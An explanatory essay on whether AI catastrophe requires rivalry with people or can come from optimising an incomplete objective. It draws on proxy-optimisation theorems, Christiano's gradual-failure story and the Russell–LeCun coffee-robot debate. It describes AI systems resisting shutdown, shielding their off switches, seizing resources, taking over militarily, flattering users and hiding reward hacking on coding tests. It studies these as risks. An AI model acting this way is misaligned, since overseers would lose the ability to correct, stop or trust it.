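# Whether an AI catastrophe requires competition with people or can come from optimisation alone

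## Zero-sum games, rivalry and competitive motives

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. In this debate, a catastrophe is either the death of most people or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. Humanity could lose control without anyone dying, just as a healthy person can permanently lose the legal right to run their own affairs.

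Researchers disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and what kind of machine could cause one. Some think the machine would have to be humanity's rival, either competing for the same things or trying to beat people. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives as one reason for doubting extinction that "AI is not competing for resources with human beings". Others think a capable enough system could ruin people while pursuing a goal unrelated to them. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, which is hostile to this idea, repeats its best-known slogan, that the machine wouldn't hate anyone but people "are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

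The slogan that an AI could use your atoms for something else describes a kind of rivalry, since atoms that two parties can both use are a resource, even though its proponents say no rivalry is needed. Much of the argument goes wrong in this way because "competition" can mean a pattern of payoffs, a shortage or a motive, and people can easily switch between these meanings without noticing.

### The vocabulary

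An optimisation process selects outcomes that score high on some measure, called its objective. A navigation app searching for the fastest route is a small example, with travel time saved as its objective. A market also counts, though it isn't a single device that makes plans, and so does the training of a neural network, in which a procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce an error score. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a paper sceptical of extinction scenarios, describes training as a search over a landscape defined by "human-chosen objectives and datasets". The paper uses this point to cast doubt on the idea of machines that redesign themselves. The point is less reassuring about harm, because a person who chooses an objective can leave things out of it.

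Suppose the app starts sending lorries past a school because the street saves forty seconds. The danger to the children is a side effect, meaning a result that the optimiser neither aims at nor uses as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the idea with a standard pair of cases. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will. A tactical bomber hits a military target, knowing that just as many civilians will die. The deaths the tactical bomber causes are a side effect even though he foresees them, so a side effect need not be an accident.

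One rough check is to imagine that the civilians miraculously survive the bombing. The tactical bomber's plan still works, but the terror bomber's fails. The check is less reliable when the harm is very close to the means, a problem that has no agreed solution according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The same entry describes Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Everyone disapproves of a catastrophe, so some care is needed before calling one intentional.

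Indifference means giving another party's welfare no weight, positive or negative. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that powerful parties with clashing goals mostly end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other, and that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine able to do most of what people can do, would probably do the same. The essay gives the example of plankton, to which most people are indifferent, but it also mentions the rainforest species that people have harmed with just as little ill will. An AGI focused on the game of Go might leave human life alone, while one set on reshaping the Earth into a perfect sphere would not. Indifference alone does not protect anyone, and plankton are safe, so far as they are, because few human projects interfere with them.

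Rivalry over resources is a situation in which two parties need the same scarce thing, whatever either feels about the other. Two drivers approaching the last parking space are rivals even if they are old friends. A competitive motive is wanting to do better than another party, or wanting that party to lose, for its own sake, like an employee who would turn down a raise because a colleague's would be larger. Psychologists measure this motive in people. *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?*, a study of 8,021 people, mostly students, from 31 countries and regions, used a test with nine menus like this one, in points for oneself and for a hypothetical other person:

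- 480 for oneself and 480 for the other, the prosocial choice
- 540 and 280, the individualistic choice
- 480 and 80, the competitive choice

The competitor accepts 60 fewer points than the individualist to increase the lead from 260 to 400. Of the 6,672 people who chose consistently enough to classify, 53.9% were prosocial, 32.4% individualistic and 13.7% competitive. Indifference here means what psychologists call individualism, which was more than twice as common as the wish to win, at least in this sample.

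A zero-sum game is an interaction in which whatever one side gains the other loses, so the total never changes. Two friends playing poker, with no casino taking a cut, are in a zero-sum game as far as the money goes. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer*, an essay on the term, distinguishes resources from utilities, the numbers game theory uses to record how strongly each party prefers each outcome. Theft is zero-sum in property, but it may be far from zero-sum in utility if a starving person takes a loaf from someone with a full larder.

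Utilities have no common unit. Multiplying one player's utilities by 100 changes the totals but leaves that player's preferences and best moves the same, so adding two players' utilities means nothing until someone fixes a scale for comparing them. A better test is whether there is one outcome that both players prefer to another. If there is, the game is not zero-sum on any scale. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved the converse for two players in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*. They allowed randomised strategies and assumed that any change of play either leaves both expected payoffs unchanged or raises one and lowers the other. They showed that every such game can be turned into a zero-sum game by rescaling and shifting the payoffs.

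Many conflicts are not zero-sum. War is not, because it destroys things that both sides could have kept by settling, as Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain in *Causes of War*. This is apparently easy to miss. *“Zero Sum,” Framing Games, and Pareto* recounts a story from Thomas Schelling, who applied game theory to conflict. A prominent political theorist told Schelling how much his book had helped, and it turned out that the theorist had never before understood that a conflict could be anything other than zero-sum.

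A positive-sum interaction can still leave someone worse off. If one party gains $5 and another loses $2, the sum is positive, but the second party has still lost. *Positive sum doesn’t mean “win-win”* (2026) makes this point. One of its examples is land that a government takes without payment to build a railway. The winners could compensate the landowner, but only if their gains are transferable and something enforces their promise to pay.

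### A machine with three actions

Suppose a machine runs a large industrial plant and has three possible actions. It can run the plant with filters on the chimneys, which lowers output slightly. It can run the plant at full output without filters, and the fumes ruin the air that people breathe (the machine has no use for air). Or it can divert some of its output to making people's lives even worse. A payoff of 0 for people means ruin, and a negative payoff means something worse. Assume for now that the machine's payoffs and people's payoffs are on a common scale.

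| Action | Machine | People | Total | Machine minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 9 | 8 | 17 | 1 |
| Full | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Spiteful | 8 | −5 | 3 | 13 |

The totals differ, so the game is not zero-sum on this scale. No other scale would make it zero-sum either, because both sides do better with the restrained action than with the spiteful one.

The machine's choice depends on its objective. An indifferent maximiser considers only its own payoff and picks full. A competitor maximises the difference between its payoff and people's, so it picks spiteful, which lowers its own payoff by 2 and people's by 5 compared with full. A machine that cares somewhat about people adds their payoff, multiplied by a weight *w*, to its own. Restrained then scores 9 + 8*w* and full scores 10, so it picks restrained once *w* exceeds 1/8.

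The same formula covers the other two machines, with *w* = 0 for the indifferent one and *w* = −1 for the competitor. So a machine's "motive" need only mean the sign and size of *w*. Spiteful scores 8 − 5*w*, which is higher than full's score only when *w* is below −0.4.

The example's numbers are invented, so it shows only that ruin is possible without a zero-sum game or a wish to win. The machine's choice depends on the 1 unit it loses through restraint. If using the filters lost it nothing, the indifferent machine would have no reason to prefer either action. If it relied on healthy people to maintain the plant, restraint might yield 11, and it would spare them without caring about them. Richards and colleagues make essentially this argument when they write that AI systems depend on people for energy, chips and repairs, and that a superintelligence (a system better than people at almost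 any mental task) would recognise this and try to preserve them. They accept that the argument weakens if mining, shipping and chip-making all become fully automatic.

The people in the example also do nothing, whereas real people would try to switch the plant off. A critic could fairly say that no machine could run at full capacity until it had beaten them in some sort of contest. That seems right, but the contest would arise from what the machine was already doing and wouldn't require a wish to win.

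Without the spiteful action, the competitor compares a lead of 1 with a lead of 10 and picks full, as the indifferent machine does. An observer who saw only that choice could not tell which machine had made it, so behaviour alone may not reveal motive. Even with all three actions available, a mildly competitive machine, with *w* = −0.2 for example, still picks full.

Removing the spiteful action also makes the game zero-sum in the technical sense. Only (9, 8) and (10, 0) remain, and multiplying the machine's payoffs by 8 makes the total 80 in both cases. Any choice between two outcomes that two parties rank in opposite orders has this form, including a couple's disagreement over which of two films to see. Whether a game is zero-sum depends partly on which options are available, so it is a poor guide to the players' attitudes.

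Psychologists have difficulty reading motives from choices in practice. The participants in *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?* also took a second test, in which most items have no separate competitive option. It classed only 2.7% of them as competitors. On two of the items where individualists and competitors have the same best choice, the people classed as individualists by the first test did not differ from those it classed as competitors, and on a third they differed only slightly. Historians face a similar problem with much less data. Baliga and Sjöström note that many writers explain the First World War by each power's fear of being struck first, while Fritz Fischer blamed Germany's ambitions to expand. They say the dispute shows how hard it is to discern true motives.

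Experiments can distinguish competitors from individualists by offering choices in which beating the other party means getting less for oneself. Repeated play also helps. The study cites earlier experiments with partners who copied whatever the participant had done in the previous round. Individualists learned to cooperate with such partners because they gained more by doing so, while competitors tended not to cooperate.

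### What "requires competition" could mean

"An AI catastrophe requires competition" is at least three claims.

The claim could mean that a catastrophe requires a competitive motive in the machine. The three-action example refutes this as a claim about what is possible. It does not refute the weaker claim that machines without such a motive are unlikely to do great harm, which depends on how often the full action scores higher than the restrained one.

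The claim that an AI catastrophe requires competition could mean that it requires rivalry over resources. Richards and colleagues come close to this when they stress that people supply AI systems with what those systems need, but their account of extinction includes other causes. They write that one species can end another by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and they argue that none of these applies to current AI. Their example of an altered environment is the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped to kill off three-quarters of all species. This example does not depend on the plants needing what the dying species lost. Calling it rivalry because a liveable atmosphere is also a resource would make every fatal side effect a form of rivalry, and the claim would no longer rule anything out.

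The claim could also mean that there has to be competition somewhere, perhaps between third parties, such as companies that cut corners on safety to launch first, states that fear falling behind, or AI systems under something like natural selection. The machine that does the damage might then have no attitude to people. This version is the hardest to dismiss. The industrial plant has no competitors, so competition between third parties isn't strictly necessary either, but it could easily lead someone to build the plant and leave off the filters.

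All three are claims about causes. A separate matter is how the harm reaches people, and there are four routes:

- As a side effect: the system's activity destroys something that people need, and their deaths do nothing for its objective.
- For resources: people's bodies, or the land, energy and materials that keep them alive, are useful for whatever the system is pursuing.
- As a threat: people could switch the system off or, in the argument of *But why would the AI kill us*, build a second superintelligence that gets in its way, so removing them protects its objective.
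- As the aim: the objective itself counts people's suffering or defeat as a gain.

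## Harm as a side effect of an incomplete objective

A machine can cause people catastrophic harm as a side effect, even if it has no use for them and no hostility toward them. This requires only that its objective leave out something people depend on, and that the machine control enough of the world to sacrifice that thing for what the objective does include.

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that if a system is optimising a function of *n* variables and its objective depends on only *k* of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that people may hate the result if they care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

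The omitted variables take extreme values because nothing in the objective limits them. For example, a delivery firm's scheduling software might measure only parcels delivered per day. If each hour cut from the drivers' rest adds a few parcels, the software will keep cutting until no rest is left or tired drivers crash often enough to reduce deliveries. Russell claims only that this happens "often". If changing an omitted variable doesn't improve the measured ones, the system may well leave it alone.

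Russell's best-known example, from *Human Compatible* (2019), is a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the entire biomedical literature and thought of millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because testing the compounds on everyone is the fastest way to find a cure. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes the example in full.

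The tumours in this story are a means rather than a side effect, because the system is using people's bodies for trials that would fail if the tumours didn't grow. The deaths are a side effect, since the trials would go just as well if everyone survived. A clearer example of harm as a side effect would be a system that moved so much land, labour and energy into cancer research that nobody could grow enough food. In both cases, the harm comes from an objective that covers only cancer and speed.

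### Ten units of electricity

Suppose a program divides a town's 10 units of electricity, giving *x* units to factories and *y* units to the pumps that supply drinking water. It measures the factories' output, but nobody told it to count the water. The true value of the outcome to the town is ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Because ln *y* falls without limit as *y* approaches zero, no amount of factory output can make up for losing the water entirely.

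A second town has the same program, but there *y* powers an ice rink, and the true value is √*x* + √*y*. If *y* falls to zero, the rink closes and √*y* is zero, so the town loses only a limited amount of value.

In both towns, the program maximises *x*, so it keeps moving electricity out of *y* until none is left.

| *x*, *y* | Water town: ln *x* + ln *y* | Equivalent supply, evenly split | Rink town: √*x* + √*y* | Equivalent supply, evenly split |
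|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 3.22 | 10 | 4.47 | 10 |
| 9, 1 | 2.20 | 6.0 | 4.00 | 8.0 |
| 9.9, 0.1 | −0.01 | 2.0 | 3.46 | 6.0 |
| 9.99, 0.01 | −2.30 | 0.6 | 3.26 | 5.3 |
| 10, 0 | no lower limit | 0 | 3.16 | 5.0 |

The values of the two towns are on different scales, so comparing a fall of 5.52 with a fall of 1.21 means little. The "equivalent supply" columns instead give the total supply that, split evenly between the two uses, would be as good for the town as what it has. At (9.99, 0.01), the water town is as badly off as if it had lost 94% of its electricity and split the rest evenly. The equivalent loss for the rink town is a little under half, so the loss is ruinous only when the omitted thing is essential.

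Most of the damage in the water town happens when the pumps have little electricity left, and the factories gain very little from it. Reducing the pumps' share from 0.1 units to 0.01 gives the factories less than 1% more electricity and cuts the town's equivalent supply by more than two-thirds. A small correction to the objective can therefore make a large difference. If the program maximised *x* + *w* ln *y*, where *w* is the weight it gives to water, it would leave exactly *w* units for the pumps. A weight of 0.5 would leave the town with an equivalent supply of about 4.4 units instead of 0.

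The trade-off arises only when electricity is scarce. With an unlimited supply, the program could keep raising *x* without taking any from the pumps. But the trade-off doesn't require a rival, because the town wants both uses. A person who works so much overtime that she stops sleeping makes the same kind of trade without competing with anyone. If one counts the program as a rival for the electricity, that rivalry exists only because the objective omits water, and adding water in the right proportion would end it.

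### The general result

An objective like the program's is a proxy objective, meaning one that stands in for what people want and omits or distorts part of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved general results about incomplete proxies. In their model the world has *L* attributes that people value, and a person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. They make these assumptions:

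- True value is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A cost function rises with every attribute and cannot exceed a fixed limit, so lowering any attribute frees resources for the others.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot keeps improving the proxy score until it reaches, or comes as close as possible to, the best score that the resources allow. True value plays no part in what it does.

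Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute. That would raise the score, so the state could not have been final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad.

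The second theorem is about how far true value can fall. It applies when, for every level of true value, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that nobody could keep changing the world in one direction for ever without running out of resources or dropping below that level. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy and any level of true value, however low, the robot eventually pushes true value to that level or below, provided that the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot could push as far as possible while true value kept returning to a tolerable level.

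The proviso about floors is important because whether an incomplete objective is merely wasteful or fatal depends partly on physical and legal facts that have nothing to do with the objective. The water town fits the theorem if its attributes are the logarithms of *x* and *y*. If a safety switch guaranteed the pumps 1 unit, the program would stop at (9, 1), and the town would still have the equivalent of 6 units. Without the switch, there would be no limit to the fall.

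A critic could also question the assumption that lowering an attribute always frees resources. Factory workers need water, so a program that shut off the pumps completely would lose output. It would instead run them at whatever level made the factories most productive. This applies Richards and colleagues' point about AI's dependence on people to the model. It is a real objection, but the protection is narrow because the program would supply water only to workers, leaving retired people without any.

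Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each gets a score, and true value is the sum of the four scores. Limited attention and screen space mean that the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being extremely hard. As the system optimises the proxy, true value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

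In an example meant to show the danger of leaving attributes out of an objective, only two of the four attributes are measured. The best balance is 5 for each attribute, a total of 20. A system that put everything equally into the two measured attributes would get about 7.1 for each, a total of 14.1. The loss is therefore less than a third, at least if no score can drop below zero.

### Goodhart's law and the size of the loss

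Economists know the wider phenomenon as Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Neth's forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that uses the number of publications to measure successful research. Counting helps at first, but later researchers who have limited time and want a higher count publish many variations on the same paper.

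The number of papers was a fair sign of good research while nobody was trying hard to raise it. Neth uses the first theorem to explain why such correlations break down. Maximising the count takes time and effort away from everything it doesn't measure, including whatever made it a sign of good research.

Neth mainly asks when this does real harm, and he finds the compactness condition both too weak and too strong. He shows the weakness with an example in which a state (*x*, *y*) is feasible if 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20 and neither number is negative, and true value is *x* + *y*. The condition holds, and a system that maximises *x* alone ends up at about (4.25, 0). If the world started at (3, 3), true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started at (2, 2), true value rises from 4 to 4.25, and people are better off than they would be without the system, because *y* cannot fall below zero.

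The condition is too strong because it rules out every case in which true value has a lower limit, and harm can still occur in those cases. For example, the rink town's value can never fall below zero, but the town still loses the equivalent of half its electricity.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. By the first theorem, fully optimising the proxy will then leave people worse off than doing nothing. Both towns meet this condition if they start from an even split. A rink town that starts with 1 unit in each use and 8 units idle does not, because putting everything into the factories raises its value from 2 to 3.16.

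Actual Balance only requires a ranking of states from better to worse, so it can show that people will lose, but not that they will lose much. To measure the loss, Neth compares the proxy's end point with both the present and the best attainable state. The second comparison matters because finding out what people really value takes resources. If those resources are worth more than the gap between the proxy's end point and the best state, people do better to use the proxy and accept the loss. This is presumably why sensible organisations keep using test scores and sales targets they know are imperfect.

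All of this concerns the long run. Neth says the model does not show how quickly a proxy goes bad, and a weak optimiser might never get near the extremes. He thinks AI deserves special concern because training applies strong optimisation pressure and because a single system could operate worldwide.

People could also change the objective before it does much damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work if the robot is efficient, meaning it never wastes resources and lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a measured one. People keep rewriting the objective to cover the attributes that matter most at the time, and each round improves their lives a little. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not interfere with their rewriting. The guarantee fails if the robot may be inefficient, because it might then destroy a huge amount of some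 omitted attribute for a minute gain in a measured one. In the worst case, the only safe policy is then to switch it off immediately.

Neth objects that this remedy assumes away the original problem. People use proxies because they can't measure everything they value, and they would have to know how much each attribute matters in each new state to rewrite the proxy this way. He makes the more modest suggestion that people let the system run until things start getting worse, then stop it and look for a better proxy. Even this requires them to notice the decline in time, know that the system caused it, and be able to switch the system off.

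### A society that optimises what it can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a society that drifts into catastrophe because it keeps getting better at achieving what is easy to measure. He presents this as more realistic than a malicious machine suddenly overpowering everyone.

Christiano gives the example of a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick test shows whether it has succeeded. Similarly, police can reduce reported crime more easily than crime itself. People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap because it can search an enormous number of strategies for ones that score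 highly.

In his scenario, companies that maximise profit eventually do it mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors try to change the world with their wealth, and their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints. For a while people notice these problems and improve the measures. But the system becomes too complicated for people to repair by reasoning, so they hand the repairs to automated trial and error, which needs its own measure of success. There may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People end up unable to influence the direction of their society, and this permanent loss of control is a catastrophe even if the measurement problem itself kills no one.

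Organisations have always chased measurable targets, often stupidly, and society has survived. Christiano thinks the future could be different because people who think and argue about the future have so far been a strong force in shaping it, but their reasoning will become weaker relative to strategies found by trial and error. His essay supports this prediction more with a story than with evidence. Better tools could also help people measure things that are hard to measure now. The story still involves some competition, since Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily.

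Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, raised a different objection in the comments. He thought such stories mislead readers into believing that no robot armies seize control, and he cited a Vox article that had summarised Christiano's first scenario as one of human irrelevance. On Shulman's reading, AI systems with badly chosen proxies or a tendency to seek influence end up controlling or creating the military forces that matter. They then take what they need from people, who could not fight back even if united.

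Christiano agreed that robot armies mattered in the second half of his essay, about AI systems that seek influence, but he did not expect them to be an early problem in the measurement story. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by having them take actions predicted to lead to videos that people would rate as acceptable. Shulman replied that a system could get good ratings by tampering with the camera, a danger Christiano had described elsewhere. Christiano thought tampering would come late, because most plausible ways of doing it would leave early signs that a weaker AI could spot.

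He conceded that the measurement story was misleading in one respect, because the period it describes might be short, with a robot takeover perhaps about a year later. Shulman doubted that the period was stable at all. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI, meaning AI that mostly does what they want, would use it to make better AI and reverse most of the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to reverse it would go on to lose almost everything.

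Shulman's objection casts doubt on the idea that side effects alone could lead a society to catastrophe, but it doesn't imply a competitive motive, since an army could serve an objective as dull as making a country look prosperous. Like the people around the industrial plant, real townspeople without water would try to stop the program, and it would ruin them only if something kept them out. Christiano's story avoids this difficulty by supposing that people are confused about what is happening to them. That is believable for a slow loss of influence but much less so for mass death, which is very hard to hide. A side effect could kill most people without a fight if it were too fast or too irreversible for anyone to respond, as an industrial by-product that ruined the air might be. Otherwise, a catastrophe seems to require a struggle at some point.

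### Whether understanding the instruction is enough

Thorstad, a philosopher, objects to Russell's example on different grounds, as part of a broader argument against the claim that AI agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power. He accepts that machines sometimes exploit badly specified goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, but it learned to turn the red brick on its end and let go.

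Those systems had no information about what anyone wanted. Thorstad argues that we can't simply assume a superintelligence would be so ignorant, or that people would have to give it goals in such a primitive form. He told GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best language model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. It answered no, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering without causing needless harm.

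The request "Cure cancer as quickly as possible" leaves out almost everything people care about, and the model filled in the gaps. This is a good argument against the idea that a machine would take every instruction literally. If future systems follow instructions in the same way, a careless request is unlikely to kill us.

But a system can understand a value without acting on it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proofs do not depend on what the robot knows. A robot could know everything about drinking water, including how much people need it, and still reduce the supply to its minimum if water did not count towards its objective. Training also rewards a language model for answers that people or automatic tests score highly, so the proxy that matters may be the score rather than the instruction. An answer can score highly without being what the user wanted.

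There is some evidence that incomplete objectives lead language models to misbehave. Neth cites research showing that models trained on human feedback become flattering and deceptive because users like it, and that language models exploit flaws in the scoring of coding problems and hide the fact. A model that cheats on a coding test could probably explain, if asked, why cheating is wrong. Thorstad's test is also weak because he named the atrocity himself and asked about it in a conversation with nothing at stake, whereas Russell worries about omissions that nobody thinks to ask about.

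Thorstad's argument about degree is harder to answer. He expects every system to be misaligned to some extent, meaning that its objectives lead to conduct people don't want. For example, a system might care slightly too much about people drinking green tea. A catastrophe would require a much larger error. The system might give far too little weight to people losing control of their future, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that loss, which he calls rapid swamping. He grants that some badly specified rewards will escape detection, but says more argument is needed to show that the resulting errors would be this large. Flattery and cheating at coding tests don't show that they would be.

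Rapid swamping shows that a system could care about people a fair amount and still ruin them. For the machine with three actions, a weight of just over 1/8 on people's payoff was enough to make it choose restraint. If running at full output had been worth 25 to the machine instead of 10, the weight would have had to exceed 2, so even a machine that valued people's payoff exactly as much as its own would have taken the filters off.

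## How a goal with no rival in it can create rivalry

The program that starved the town's pumps could ruin people only if something kept them from stopping it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro thought a capable machine might itself resist being stopped, almost whatever its goal. Omohundro (2008) claimed that even a chess-playing robot, built without special precautions, would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for other people's safety. The choice of chess alluded to a remark by Ron Arkin. In *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), Omohundro recalls that Arkin had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some of the audience might wish he were discussing chess machines.

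Chess is a slightly awkward example because it has an opponent. But the engineer who could unplug the machine isn't that opponent, so any conflict with the engineer has to come from something other than the rivalry in the game.

### Five premises

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve its final goals. He held that a few instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can't assume that a very intelligent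 machine would abandon a silly goal.

Getting from there to a conflict with people takes five premises:

1. The machine picks the actions that best promote its final goal.
2. It achieves more of that goal if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gets more resources.
3. People can switch it off or change its goal, and they hold resources it could use.
4. Its goal gives people's welfare too little weight to outweigh what it would gain by acting against them.
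5. It can overcome their resistance at an acceptable cost.

The list does not include a wish to win. Each premise is open to dispute, including the assumption that the machine would have a goal at all. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the arguments. They cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who thinks systems with goals would be better at complex tasks, so developers might build them on purpose or training might produce them by accident. They also cite Eric Drexler, who thinks developers can and should build advanced AI without such goals.

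The premise about survival and resources is the core of Bostrom's thesis. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, points out that the chess robot wins no more games once someone unplugs it, so it would resist being unplugged. It would also resist an engineer who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It could spend money on chess books and tutors, and use extra computing power to search more moves. But a machine whose goal is to do nothing has little use for any of this, and a very poor machine might accept payment for changing its goals to promote somebody's products. Bales and colleagues also report a doubt about self-improvement, which is usually listed as a convergent goal. A machine might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor.

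A machine could get something useful that people own in several ways. Omohundro's list runs from trade through manipulation and theft to murder, and he also expects machines to look for better ways of using what they already have, such as solar and fusion energy. Whether a machine trades or steals depends on how much weight it gives to people and how well they can defend themselves.

Omohundro calls these drives tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. He says the chess robot becomes a killer because nothing in its goal counts against murder, and he compares the robot to a paranoid sociopath fixated on chess. He proposes that designers add "prosocial terms" to the goal and that society build laws and enforcement for machines, much as it has for human sociopaths.

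### Fetching the coffee

In Russell's version, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a goal that involves no opponent. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell concluded that the robot would press the button as part of its best plan, without any hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct.

Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 5% chance that someone switches the robot off on the way. The robot can rule this out by interfering with people, which lowers its score by 0.01. Its expected score is 0.95 if it leaves people alone and 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 if it interferes, so it interferes. The gain comes entirely from the coffee, since the person's loss adds nothing to the score.

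A designer can reverse the choice by adding a penalty of more than 0.04 for interfering. But if the delivery is worth 1,000 instead of 1, leaving people alone scores 950 and interfering scores 999.99, so the penalty has to exceed 49.99. In general, the penalty must exceed *pR* − *c*, where *R* is the reward, *p* is the chance of a shutdown and *c* is the amount subtracted for preventing one.

Russell also said that the robot would press the button however small the chance of a shutdown. This is true in his version, where pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward. If the reward is 1 and pressing the button subtracts 0.01 from it, the robot leaves people alone whenever the chance of a shutdown is below 1%.

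Stuart Russell gave the example of the coffee robot in 2019, in a Facebook thread that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. The thread began with a link to an article in which Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people conflate intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun gave several replies to Russell's example.

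One of his points was that the robot's interest in survival disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This is consistent with the formula, because *pR* is zero when the robot has no reward left to lose. But the interest disappears only in jobs that end. A robot that expects to serve coffee for years would lose a lot of reward if it were shut down this morning, so it is closer to the robot with a reward of 1,000.

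His main reply was that nobody would be stupid enough to build a very powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, or without a way to add more when problems appeared. He compared it to building cars without brakes. Such a safeguard works like the penalty, so it has to be large enough, and it also has to cover the right actions. Zador unintentionally described an action it might miss when he objected that an omnipotent robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. A penalty for hurting people would not discourage this. Russell answered that one of the things he was trying to avoid was a robot that could prevent anyone from ever switching it off. A coffee robot behind a forcefield would only be a nuisance, but if a machine in charge of most of the economy had one, humanity might have lost control of its future without anyone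 dying.

Zador's better objection is that attacking people is dangerous for a robot that is not omnipotent, because they retaliate, perhaps with protector robots built to stop other robots from killing. The table shows how large the risk of retaliation would have to be to deter the robot, assuming people would destroy it before it delivered anything. The chance of a shutdown is still 5%, and interfering still reduces the robot's reward by 0.01.

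| Reward | Score if it leaves people alone | Score if it interferes safely | Penalty needed to stop it | Risk of retaliation needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | over 0.04 | over 4% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.99 | over 0.49 | over 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999.99 | over 49.99 | over 4.999% |

The penalty has to grow with the reward, but the risk of retaliation needed to deter the robot hardly changes, because retaliation would take away the reward itself. Zador's safeguard therefore keeps working as the stakes rise, until the machine is strong enough that fighting people is safer than leaving them alone. LeCun thought this wouldn't happen, because a specialised machine built to neutralise a rogue one would always win given similar computing resources.

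Much of the rest of the thread was about whether people could correct a bad objective in time. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. He meant this as evidence that organisations fix their mistakes, but Russell took it as evidence that clever people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. As far as I can tell from the facts in the thread, both were right, since the company made the mistake and then changed course.

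LeCun concluded that the disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine whose objective was both bad and impossible to modify. Omohundro's point about checkers implies that a machine that planned ahead would have a reason to stop people from changing its objective, whereas Facebook's recommendation system did nothing to stop the company from changing its own. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, worried that a badly chosen objective, which does limited and local damage when an agent is weak, would do more damage with less warning as agents grew more powerful. He suspected that LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and that Russell was not.

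*Fetch The Coffee!*, an essay written in response, makes a stronger case for LeCun's side. It distinguishes a simple machine with coffee-fetching wired into it from a general servant that can carry out new kinds of requests. The simple machine could kill someone only in the way that factory equipment can. The servant has to work out whose coffee to fetch and how much, and to understand that a picture of a cup won't do. As with Thorstad's cancer request, it would be odd if a servant that understood all this failed to understand that the person asking for coffee wouldn't want a bystander killed to get it.

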